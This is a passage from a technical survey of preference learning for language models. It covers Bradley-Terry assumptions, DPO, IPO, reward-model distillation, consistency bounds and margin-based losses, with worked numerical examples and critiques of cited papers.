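A prompt with 100 responses has 4,950 pairs but only 99 independent score differences. If the scores match the log-odds of every pair, then $\mu(y,y') = \sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, where $\mu(y,y')$ is the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. This is the Bradley-Terry model, so a single score per response can match all the log-odds only if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. If it holds, the match is exact, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that the logistic loss recovers the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), a large statistical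 literature confirms that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters in this case.

The match fails under other plausible models of judges. Sun and colleagues also consider judges whose biases differ by a Gaussian random amount instead of a logistic one. This gives Louis Thurstone's older model, $\mu(y,y') = \Phi(r^*(y)-r^*(y'))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose $r^*$ is 1 higher for A than for B, and 1 higher for B than for C. Thurstone's model gives a preference probability of 0.841 for each of these pairs and 0.977 for A over C. A logistic model that fits the first two pairs adds their log-odds and predicts 0.966 for the third. The discrepancy is small, but no choice of scores lets the logistic model match all three probabilities.

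A larger departure can reverse the order. Suppose 55% of judges prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. Judges with mixed tastes can easily produce such figures. Majorities rank the responses A, B, C without a cycle. But if each pair is equally common in the data, the logistic loss gives A a score of 0.89, B a score of 1.33 and C a score of 0. B scores higher than A because, at the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted average chance of winning must equal its actual average, which is 0.70 for B and 0.55 for A. The squared loss also puts B first.

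The hinge loss can fail to recover the true ranking even when the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 0.61, 0.41 and 0, so that judges prefer A to B with probability 0.55, B to C with probability 0.60 and A to C with probability 0.647. The scores that minimize the hinge loss are 1, 1 and 0, which tie A with B. Raising A would reduce the loss on A and B at a rate of 0.10, but it would also put A more than 1 above C, where the loss on A and C rises at a rate of 0.35 because 35% of judges prefer C. Lowering B instead would increase the loss on B and C by more than it reduces the loss on A and B.

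These examples illustrate Duchi and colleagues' general warning that convex losses that are consistent for two-way classification can be inconsistent for ranking, even when there is little noise. Tang and colleagues state consistency for models that take both responses as input and can output any $\Delta$ for each pair. For models that score responses one at a time, they only conjecture that some of the results carry over when the Bradley-Terry assumption is roughly right.

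### Order consistency and the classifier alternative

A developer who needs only the order of responses may not need to model probabilities. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their study, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) propose order consistency as the common aim of reward modelling. They assume only that judges pick the truly better response with a probability $\xi$ that starts at one half and rises with the true gap between the two responses. The order that agrees with the most judgments is then the true order, whatever the exact shape of $\xi$.

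They also prove a bound for imperfect models, but it is weak. A model that agreed with 99% of the annotations would be guaranteed to match the true order on only 60% of pairs, minus the share of pairs that judges get right less than about 97% of the time. At 95% agreement, the formula guarantees at most about 11%. The argument for order consistency therefore rests on the ideal case and on experiments.

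One alternative to the Bradley-Terry model is an ordinary classifier. Each comparison becomes two training examples, the chosen response labelled "win" and the rejected one labelled "loss". The classifier learns the probability that a response wins against a typical opponent, and the log-odds of that probability are the response's score. A pair can be ordered wrongly only if the classifier mislabels at least one of the two responses, so reducing the mislabelling rate lowers an upper limit on ordering errors. This method doesn't need a network that processes both responses together, and developers can use standard tools such as decision trees.

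Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, and every pair is compared equally often. The responses then win 80.6%, 50% and 19.4% of their comparisons, so the classifier's scores are 1.42, 0 and −1.42. The order is right, but the gaps between adjacent scores are 1.42 instead of 1, and they would change with a different set of opponents.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier with the same type of network, and a classifier built from decision trees. All three took fixed numerical representations of the text as input. The runs varied the language model (three models, each with and without supervised fine-tuning), the dataset (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts), the sampling method, the number of annotations (5,000 to 40,000) and the annotation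 quality. An existing reward model supplied the true rewards and the preference labels, with random errors added to between 5% and 38% of the labels. Sun and colleagues then had each of the three pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and measured its success by the true reward of its picks.

The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose, though the Bradley-Terry network was ahead when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' overall advantage is surprising because the simulated judges satisfied the Bradley-Terry assumption exactly. They chose correctly with probability $\sigma(b\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true gap and $b$ sets their accuracy. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry model should therefore have done at least as well as a classifier, so the advantage must come from how the methods handle limited,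 noisy data. Best-of-500 selection also depends only on order, so the experiment couldn't measure any harm from distorted magnitudes, which would matter in KL-regularised training.

Sun and colleagues also had the simulated judge compare answers to different prompts, since neither approach mathematically requires both responses to answer the same prompt. Reward models trained on these comparisons did better, especially when answers to the same prompt were close in quality. In that case, comparing across prompts gives larger gaps in quality, which lead to fewer wrong labels. The simulated judge can always make these comparisons because it scores every response on a common scale, but a person may have no such scale for comparing a good poem with a correct proof.

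### Three ways to unify the losses

Tang and colleagues' generalised preference optimisation extends this view of reward modelling as classification to methods that train the policy directly. Define the implicit score difference of a policy, before multiplication by $\beta$, as

$$\Delta_\pi = \log\frac{\pi(y^c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r\mid x)}.$$

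Any classification loss $f$ then becomes a training loss $\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\Delta_\pi)]$ for the policy. The logistic curve gives DPO, the hinge gives SLiC, and the squared curve gives identity preference optimisation (IPO). Exponential and Savage losses give previously unnamed methods. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss is also the optimal KL-regularised policy for a reward model that minimises the same $f$. Direct training therefore recovers the same information as reward modelling with the same loss, at least at the exact minimum.

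The smooth losses behave alike near the reference policy. When the difference $\Delta_\pi$ is small, each loss is equivalent, to second order, to the squared loss with $\beta$ multiplied by $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. This factor is ½ for the logistic loss, so a developer needs about twice the $\beta$ to match the squared loss. The losses differ more when $\Delta_\pi$ is large. The squared loss penalizes differences above its target, while the logistic and exponential losses keep pushing the responses apart, though ever more weakly.

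To test how much this matters in training, Tang and colleagues had an 11-billion-parameter model relabel a summarisation dataset and act as the true judge. They then trained smaller policies with six losses and many values of $\beta$. All six losses reached a similar peak win rate at a similar KL divergence, but the peak came at a $\beta$ of about 1 for the squared loss and its truncated variant, and mostly about 10 for the others. The losses also performed about equally in a second summarisation test, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge. The value of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of loss. These experiments cover only one task, but they suggest that tuning $\beta$ can make up for much of the difference in magnitudes.

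Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization*, use proper losses to explain why the parts of DPO fit together. A loss on predicted probabilities is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability can do no better, on average, than to report it. The best-known example is the log-loss, which equals $-\log q$ when the forecaster gave probability $q$ to what happened. Substituting $q = \sigma(\Delta)$ gives the logistic loss. The KL divergence is the extra log-loss, on average, from reporting the wrong distribution instead of the true one. DPO's penalty, its model of judges and its training loss therefore all derive from the log-loss.

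They also ask what judges must be like for scores to exist at all. Their main condition is a form of monotonicity. Suppose judges prefer A to B at least as strongly as D to E, and B to C at least as strongly as E to F. They must then prefer A to C at least as strongly as D to F. Together with some technical conditions on lotteries and abstention, this implies that

$$\mu(y,y') = F\big(u(y) - u(y')\big)$$

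for some score $u$ and some strictly increasing curve $F$. The Bradley-Terry model sets $F = \sigma$, and Thurstone's sets $F = \Phi$. If judges may abstain, $F(z)+F(-z)$ can be less than 1. The existence of a score is thus a weaker assumption than the Bradley-Terry model, which also fixes the curve. Zhou and colleagues show that a developer can change the curve and the loss and still train the policy directly. Changing the penalty is less simple. Among proper losses, only the one behind the KL divergence lets a response's reward depend on that response's probability alone.

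*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) describes Opal, an algorithm that helps identify which of the many variants differ in substance. Opal rewrites a pairwise objective as a sequence of three operations on the score difference: adding terms, multiplying by a weight, and applying a curve. The objective has a standard form if the added terms are differences of scores, the weights depend only on the prompt, and the curve is strictly monotone. Two objectives with the same standard form are equivalent. A simple test for the first condition is to add the differences around a cycle, $\Delta(A,B)+\Delta(B,C)+\Delta(C,A)$. If they come from a single score, the total is zero. The Bradley-Terry model requires the same additivity of the log-odds.

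Gaikwad applied the test to 33 methods. Ten of them, including DPO and several derived from game theory, had the same standard form, while eight had no standard form. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, rescales rewards within each batch, so the same pair of responses can have different weights depending on the policy's other responses in that batch.

The classification is less clear about the curve, which matters most for magnitudes. Gaikwad defines equivalence as identical preference orderings and optimal decisions, and in one place says that two methods are equivalent if their score terms match. DPO and IPO both use the log-ratio as their score, so they would be equivalent by that standard, yet the table of results separates them. IPO also fails the third condition as Gaikwad states it, because its squared loss is not monotone (it falls and then rises). The test can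 identify algebraically identical methods, but whether a different curve makes a different objective depends on whether the developer needs only the preference order or also the size of the gaps.

### Unanimous labels and unbounded rewards

If every judge prefers A to B, the log-odds are infinite. The logistic loss on the pair is then $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which has no minimum because it keeps falling as the score difference $\Delta$ grows. Reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises $\Delta$ from 4.6 to 9.2, and further training raises it more. The exponential loss also has no minimum. The squared loss is minimized at a difference of 1, and the hinge loss at any difference of at least 1.

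This can happen even when judges would disagree, because each pair usually gets only one judgment, and a single judgment makes the recorded share either 0 or 1. Unlimited data helps only if each pair gets many judgments or the model generalises across similar pairs instead of fitting each one separately.

Reward differences are also difficult to estimate for near-unanimous pairs. Sun and colleagues' error bound for these differences contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 for an evenly divided pair ($p=0.5$), 21 at $p=0.95$ and 101 at $p=0.99$. They conclude that comparisons should involve responses fairly close in quality.

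*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) derives the consequence for DPO, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set the probability of each response freely. Under these assumptions, the implicit score difference of each recorded pair is infinite at every global minimum of the DPO loss, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty from which DPO derives does not prevent this, because no finite weight on the penalty can offset an infinite reward.

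The loss can be low even when the chosen response is unlikely. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to a chosen response, a rejected one and a third that appears in no comparison, and the trained policy gives them probabilities of $10^{-3}$, $10^{-30}$ and about 0.999. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit score difference is $0.1\times\log 10^{27} \approx 6.2$, and the loss is only 0.002. Yet the policy almost always writes the third response, which no judge has seen. Fisch and colleagues prove that the loss can approach its minimum in this way, as long as the probabilities of the rejected responses go to zero and those of the chosen ones stay above zero. They describe this as an unusual form of overfitting, in which the model may almost never produce the good examples in its own training data.

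### Identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose IPO as a remedy. Their general objective maximises the average of $\Psi(\mu(y,y'))$ minus a KL penalty, where $\Psi$ is an increasing function that plays the same role as Zhang and Ranganath's $h$. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, this is the usual KL-regularised objective, and a unanimous preference has infinite value. IPO uses the probability itself:

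$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\rho}\big[\mu(y,y')\big] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho$ is the policy that wrote the compared responses, and $\tau$ is the penalty weight. The reward of a response is its average chance of beating a response from $\rho$, which lies between 0 and 1. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, the optimal policy is proportional to

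$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\rho}\big[\mu(y,y')\big]\Big),$$

and developers can find it from recorded pairs by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta_\pi - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2\Big].$$

This is the squared loss from the table, with a target of $1/(2\tau)$ instead of 1. For two responses, the best difference is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$, which stays finite at $p=1$. The next table shows how much each method multiplies the reference policy's odds in favour of the preferred response. With $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.25$, the two multipliers are nearly equal when judges are almost evenly divided.

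| Share of judges who prefer A | DPO, $\beta = 1$ | IPO, $\tau = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 6.0 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 7.1 |
| 1 | unbounded | 7.4 |

Even with unlimited data, the result depends on which responses are compared, because a response's average chance of winning depends on its opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the IPO optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling of responses and the reference policy. When the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the comparisons connect all the responses, DPO's ideal optimum doesn't depend on the sampling in this way.

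A fixed target can also be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss on a pair still gives the rejected response more probability if the reference policy favoured it strongly enough. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, and $\tau = 0.1$. At zero loss, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{1/(2\tau)} = e^5 \approx 148$, so the rejected response is still about seven times as likely.

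*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the IPO loss also controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. Both could become very unlikely while the loss stays at zero, and the probability would again go to responses outside the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues claim in their abstract that IPO has an advantage over DPO "on some illustrative examples", but Tang and colleagues found no clear advantage in their summarisation experiments once they had tuned $\beta$. IPO reliably prevents infinite score differences, but there is little evidence that this improves a real language model.

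### Reward-model distillation

Fisch and colleagues keep the log-odds scale and change the source of the target. They first train an ordinary reward model $r$ on the comparisons, and then train the policy so that its implicit score differences match those of $r$. For two responses to the same prompt, let $\Delta_r$ be the difference between their scores under $r$ and $\Delta_\pi$ the difference between their log-ratios, as before. The loss is

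$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_r - \beta\,\Delta_\pi)^2\big].$$

If $r$ scores one response 2 higher than another and $\beta = 0.5$, the target for $\Delta_\pi$ is 4, and the loss penalises the policy for exceeding it. The pairs need no labels, so developers can generate as many as they like. When the pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimises this loss is exactly the optimal KL-regularised policy for $r$. The proof doesn't use the Bradley-Terry assumption. Full coverage also leaves no unseen responses for the policy to shift probability to.

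Because a single reward model may be wrong, Fisch and colleagues add a pessimistic version of distillation that uses several. The policy must improve on the reference policy according to whichever reward model rates the improvement lowest. If the set of reward models is too small, it may contain no good approximation to the true reward. If it is too large, any change will score worse under at least one model, and the policy will stay at the reference policy. In their experiments, distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data were unbiased. When the data were biased, it performed significantly better, and the pessimistic version was particularly effective.

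Distillation moves the problem of magnitudes to the reward model, which has usually been trained on the same single judgments with the same logistic loss. Its scores will also drift apart if it is flexible enough and training continues. They are finite when training stops, but for a pair with one recorded vote, the size of the score difference depends on when the developers stopped, how strongly they penalised large scores, and what the model learned from similar pairs. Fisch and colleagues argue that regularisation is easier to apply to a separate reward model than to a policy, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* likewise attributes part of DPO's instability to losing the regularisation that a separate reward model provides.

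## What changes when the model is limited

The consistency results so far assume the scores can take whatever values minimise the loss. A real reward model has a fixed network and a finite amount of training, so raising the score of one response usually moves the scores of others. Among the scorers this network can represent, the one with the lowest loss may have a ranking error well above the lowest achievable. Different pairs can pull the same parameters in opposite directions, and the network may represent two responses so similarly that it can hardly separate their scores.

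### From all functions to one class

Without restrictions, the logistic loss has a strong guarantee. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state it for predictors that take both responses as input and can output any score difference:

$$\text{lost accuracy} \le \sqrt{2\,\big(R_f - R_f^*\big)}.$$

Lost accuracy is the best possible agreement with the judges minus the predictor's own agreement, counting each tie as half an agreement. $R_f^*$ is the lowest logistic loss that any function achieves. If a predictor's logistic loss exceeds $R_f^*$ by 0.02, it loses at most 20 percentage points of accuracy. Guaranteeing that it loses at most one point requires an excess below 0.00005.

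A limited model may never come near $R_f^*$. Wills and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the network's limits, the failure of the Bradley-Terry assumption, and finite data. A larger network removes only the first. They measure the second by summing the judges' log-odds around a cycle of three responses, much as Gaikwad's test sums score differences. In the earlier example, where the logistic loss ranked B above A although the majority preferred A, the sum is 2.94 instead of the zero that Bradley-Terry implies, regardless of the network's size.

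A very crude scorer shows how much harm the limits of a network can do. Let the score be $w$ times the length of the response in hundreds of words, with $w$ as the only parameter, and suppose that judges agree on every pair. In 70% of pairs they prefer a response that is 100 words longer, and in the other 30% they prefer one that is 500 words shorter. A positive $w$ misorders 30% of the pairs and a negative $w$ misorders 70%. The expected logistic loss is

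$$0.7\log(1+e^{-w}) + 0.3\log(1+e^{5w}),$$

which is smallest at $w \approx -0.21$. The loss there is 0.652, while every positive $w$ has a loss above 0.693. Training to the minimum therefore selects a scorer that gets 70% of the pairs wrong. The rarer pairs win because their length difference is five times as large. Other convex losses don't help, because the slope of the expected loss at $w=0$ is $f'(0)(0.7\times 1 - 0.3\times 5)$. This is positive whenever $f$ slopes downward at zero, so the minimum always lies at a negative $w$.

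DPO has the same weakness. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), a limited policy class turns DPO into a weighted projection of the true reward onto the rewards the class can express. The resulting policy depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Even with perfect coverage, it can reverse preferences and lower the expected reward.

### Consistency bounds for a fixed class

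Learning theorists have developed guarantees that compare a scorer with the best in its own class $\mathcal{H}$. Write $R_{01}(r)$ for the share of judgments that scorer $r$ contradicts, and $R_{01}^*(\mathcal{H})$ and $R_f^*(\mathcal{H})$ for the lowest target loss and training loss in the class. An $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound has the form

$$R_{01}(r) - R_{01}^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_{01}(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_f(r) - R_f^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_f(\mathcal{H})\big)$$

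for every scorer in the class and every distribution of judgments, where $\Gamma$ is a non-decreasing function. A useful $\Gamma$ is close to zero when its argument is. Ordinary consistency concerns only the limit in which the loss reaches its minimum, and *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) points out that it guarantees nothing for approximate minimisers, which are all that training produces. An $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound covers them.

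The two terms $M$ are minimizability gaps. Each is the lowest loss that one scorer can achieve over all pairs together, minus the average of the lowest losses that the class could achieve on each pair separately. For any single pair in the length example, some $w$ brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no $w$ does so for all pairs at once. The gap is 0.652 for the training loss and 0.30 for the ranking error. At $w = -0.21$ the excess training loss is zero, but the argument of $\Gamma$ is still 0.652, so the bound doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

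*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), Zhong's doctoral thesis, extends these bounds to finite samples by adding a term for the richness of the class. It also reports that $\Gamma$ grows like a square root near zero for the usual smooth losses, so halving the bound on ranking error requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter.

### The negative theorem

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong prove that some classes have no useful bound of this form, even when both gaps are zero. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) had already shown this for linear models and networks with bounded weights.

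The theorem assumes that the class can put any single pair of responses in either order and contains the scorer that gives every response zero. Its main assumption, equicontinuity, is that for every $\epsilon > 0$, some prompt has two responses whose scores differ by less than $\epsilon$ under every scorer in the class. Bounded weights can produce such pairs. For example, if the final layer multiplies the hidden state by a weight vector of length at most 1, two responses whose hidden states are 0.01 apart can't differ in score by more than 0.01.

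Take two such responses, "Antibiotics do not work on viruses" and the same sentence with "don't", and suppose that every judge prefers the second. Let the data consist of this pair alone. No other pair competes for the parameters, so both minimizability gaps are zero. Some scorer in the class orders the pair correctly, which makes the lowest ranking error zero. The zero scorer produces a tie, and the target loss awards ties to the first response, so the zero scorer's ranking error is 1. Its training loss, however, is almost the best in the class:

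| Score difference in favour of the judges' choice | Logistic loss | Excess over the best in the class | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.688 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 0.698 | 0.010 | 1 |

Putting the zero scorer into the bound gives $1 \le \Gamma(0.005)$. For a pair with a maximum difference of $\epsilon$, the same steps give $1 \le \Gamma(f(0)-f(\epsilon))$. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, so does $f(0)-f(\epsilon)$, because $f$ is continuous. If $\Gamma$ is continuous at zero, then $\Gamma(0) \ge 1$, and $\Gamma$ is at least 1 everywhere because it never decreases. The bound then shows at best that the excess ranking error is at most 1, which is true of any scorer.

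This is compatible with the guarantee for unrestricted functions. Among all functions, the lowest loss on the pair is zero, so the zero scorer's excess loss is 0.693. Using the within-class excess of 0.005 in the square-root formula would give an incorrect upper bound of 0.10 on the ranking error.

### How far the theorem reaches

With the logistic loss, every misordered or tied pair has a loss of at least 0.693, so an average loss of 0.07 leaves at most about 10% of the judgments misordered. *Mind the Gap* is therefore wrong, for this loss, to claim in its abstract that minimising the training loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. Its theorem matters when the lowest loss that the model class can reach is well above zero.

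The conclusion does not depend on how ties are counted. With half credit for ties, the zero scorer would still have an error of ½. The scorer in the last row of the table reverses the pair instead of tying it, and its loss is only 0.010 above the minimum.

A stronger objection is that the bound has to hold for every distribution, including one that consists entirely of a pair the model can hardly separate. But if such pairs make up 1% of the comparisons, misordering all of them adds at most one percentage point to the ranking error. Mao and colleagues obtain useful bounds by letting the ranker abstain, for a fixed penalty, on pairs closer than a threshold. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, abstention lowered the loss only from 8.33% to 8.25%, even at the best combination of penalty and threshold. Very close pairs evidently caused few of the errors on those images, though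 text may be different.

Language models are also unlikely to be equicontinuous. Mohri and Zhong argue that they are because networks are continuous functions, but the condition requires the same pair to have close scores under *every* network in the class. If the weights can grow without limit, some network will separate the pair's scores by any given amount. Text is also discrete, so a fixed vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many pairs. If the class can order each of them both ways, even the hardest pair has a maximum score difference above zero, and the limit $\epsilon \to 0$ cannot be taken. The calculation for a single pair still holds. If the maximum difference is 0.01, a bound that covers every distribution gives no guarantee until the loss is within 0.005 of the best in the class.

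Mohri and Zhong also prove a positive result for finite data. If judges never disagree, and the model can order every pair in the data correctly and scale up its scores without limit, then driving the logistic loss to zero also drives the ranking error to zero. With 1,000 equally common pairs, a single misordered pair adds at least 0.0007 to the average loss, so if the average loss is lower than that, every pair is ordered correctly. But equicontinuity rules out unlimited scaling, so the positive and negative theorems apply to different models. The positive theorem also depends on the unlimited growth of scores that Fisch and colleagues identified as overfitting, and it covers only pairs in the data.

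Other guarantees for limited classes depend on assumptions about the judges. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) bounds the estimation error of log-linear and smooth neural policies under the Bradley-Terry model. Randomly flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies that error by a factor on the order of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is about 1.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 20%.

Misordering near-synonyms may do little harm. If two true rewards differ by 0.01, choosing the worse response lowers the true reward by only 0.01. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 50.25% of judges would prefer the better response, so the wrong order reduces agreement by half a percentage point. The theorem's example is worse because the judges are unanimous. Unanimity can reflect a trivial but obvious difference, such as a contraction, or an important one that the network fails to represent. "Antibiotics will shorten a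 cold" and "Antibiotics won't shorten a cold" differ by only a few characters, and a network that gives them nearly the same hidden state can't penalise the false one properly.

### Margins as a remedy

Mohri and Zhong propose to restore consistency by demanding a minimum margin. In the strict version, every scorer in the class keeps every two responses to a prompt at least $\gamma$ apart, and the class can attain a difference of exactly $\gamma$ in either direction. A scorer that reverses a unanimous pair then has a loss at least $f(-\gamma)-f(\gamma)$ above the best in the class. For DPO's loss, $\log(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, this difference is exactly $\beta\gamma$. When the minimizability gaps are zero, it follows that

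$$R_{01}(r) - R_{01}^*(\mathcal{H}) \le \frac{1}{\beta\gamma}\big(R_f(r)-R_f^*(\mathcal{H})\big).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 2$, an excess loss of 0.01 allows at most five percentage points of excess ranking error.

Ordinary neural reward models don't meet this condition. If a continuous network prefers A to B for one prompt and B to A for another, and the first prompt can be changed gradually into the second, the network must score A and B equally somewhere in between. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that the bound therefore covers only models whose preferences are the same for every prompt and discontinuous models, such as decision trees. The condition also widens the range of scores, since 100 responses with scores at least $\gamma$ apart must span at least $99\gamma$.

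A softer version leaves the class alone and shifts the loss to $f(\Delta-\gamma)$, which penalises correctly ordered pairs whose margin is too small. Write $f_\gamma$ for the shifted loss. The bound becomes

$$R_{01}(r) - R_{01}^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_{01}(\mathcal{H}) \le \frac{R_{f_\gamma}(r) - R_{f_\gamma}^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_{f_\gamma}(\mathcal{H})}{f(-\gamma)} + A_\gamma(\mathcal{H}).$$

The approximation gap $A_\gamma$ is the lowest shifted loss that the class can reach on each pair, averaged over pairs and divided by $f(-\gamma)$, minus the average of the lowest ranking error on each pair. It measures the penalty for requiring a margin that the model can't reach.

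The margin does not help on the pair used in the negative theorem. With $\gamma = 1$, the logistic loss gives $f(-1) = 1.313$, and the best shifted loss on that pair is $f(0.01-1) = 1.306$, so the approximation gap is $1.306/1.313 = 0.994$. For the zero scorer, the other term adds 0.006, so the bound again allows a ranking error of 1. Without a margin, the gap would be 0.993. The new bound holds only because it includes the extra term $A_\gamma$, which accounts for nearly the whole error on this pair. This undercuts the claim in *Mind the Gap* that margins are necessary for consistency. When the model can comfortably reach the margin, the gap is small and the bound is somewhat useful.

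Mohri and Zhong also argue that a uniform margin makes a model invent differences between synonyms. Their structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) scales the margin to the distance $d(y,y')$ between the responses:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\pi - \tau\,d(y^c,y^r)\big),$$

where $\Delta_\pi$ is the difference in log-ratios from DPO and $\tau$ sets the scale. The distance may come from text embeddings or from the number of edits that turn one response into the other. With $\tau = 3.4$, a pair at distance 0.4 gets a margin of 1.36, while a pair at distance 0.02 gets 0.07. For near-synonyms the loss is therefore almost the same as DPO's, and the method accepts that their order may be wrong. The guarantee for SA-DPO also applies to a slightly different loss, which divides each pair's term by $f(-\tau d)$. The SA-DPO objective leaves out that weight.

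### Ranking losses by their tails

Suppose the model can separate two responses by at most $K$ and the loss demands a larger margin $\gamma$. For a unanimous pair, the approximation gap is then $f(K-\gamma)/f(-\gamma)$. Mohri and Zhong call this ratio the margin-capacity profile and use it to compare losses. A smaller ratio gives a tighter bound. For the polynomial hinge loss $\max(0,1-\Delta)^k$ it equals

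$$\Big(1-\frac{K}{1+\gamma}\Big)^k,$$

which falls as the degree $k$ rises. Losses that grow faster on badly misordered pairs, which they describe as having heavier tails, therefore come out ahead. They rank the cubic hinge first, then the squared losses (including IPO's), and the logistic loss last. With $K = 1$, the exact ratios are:

| Loss | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic ($\beta = 1$) | 0.62 | 0.89 |
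| Hinge | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Squared hinge | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Cubic hinge | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Exponential | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The ordering holds at each margin, but it's a weak basis for choosing a loss. Mohri and Zhong write that the polynomial ratios fall to zero as the margin grows, but their formula for the ratios rises toward 1. With $K$ fixed, larger margins weaken the guarantee for the logistic and polynomial losses. The exponential loss has the lowest ratio at $\gamma = 9$, although a margin only multiplies that loss by a constant. Raising $k$ improves the ratio without limit, so choosing a loss by its ratio always leads to a steeper one. A steeper loss gives very large weight to the worst-fitted pairs, and some of those are mislabelled in real preference data.

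### The experiments on margins

To test the ordering, Mohri and Zhong trained a language model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons with a margin of 1. They limited its capacity by training only a small set of added weights. Final accuracy over five runs was 71.6% with the logistic loss, 94.5% with the squared loss and 99.7% with the cubic hinge. They don't state whether they measured accuracy on training pairs or held-out pairs. They probably used training pairs, because people often disagree about such comparisons and a model is unlikely to predict 99.7% of choices on new ones. If so, the cubic hinge fitted the recorded labels best, including the mistaken ones. Mohri and Zhong also used the same learning rate for all three losses, whereas Tang and colleagues found little difference between losses after tuning $\beta$ for each.

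A second test used 100 pairs of near-identical responses. DPO's loss stalled at 0.170, while SA-DPO's reached 0.003. Mohri and Zhong interpret this as DPO producing a false preference to satisfy a margin. But DPO has no margin, and SA-DPO, which was meant to relax the demand to separate such responses, separated them far more. The final score differences were about 6.3 for SA-DPO and 1.7 for DPO. This is unsurprising, since the positive margin in SA-DPO's objective can only add to the pressure that DPO puts on a pair.

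Results on test pairs are more favourable. The next table compares DPO, SA-DPO and SimPO, an earlier method with a fixed margin and no reference policy. Mohri and Zhong set SA-DPO's average margin to about 0.7 to match SimPO's. "Distinct" pairs are above the median semantic distance, and "close" pairs are below it.

| Ranking accuracy on test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
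| UltraFeedback, close | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla DPO-Mix, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla DPO-Mix, close | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO led throughout, with a spread of less than one point over five runs. Its advantage over SimPO was about one point except on the most ambiguous pairs. The evidence about the quality of the resulting answers is weaker. SA-DPO won 58.5% of comparisons with DPO on 200 prompts, judged by PairRM, a model trained to compare answers. With so few prompts, the sampling error alone is about seven points either way, and PairRM's judgments may share the biases of the preference data.

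### Gradients and representation distance

A pair of similar responses can also lose out because training hardly reacts to it. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, examine how strongly each pair changes the reward model. Let $h^c$ and $h^r$ be the final hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. The score difference is $\Delta = w\cdot(h^c-h^r)$, where $w$ is now the weight vector of the last layer, and the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to $w$ has length

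$$\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\|h^c-h^r\|.$$

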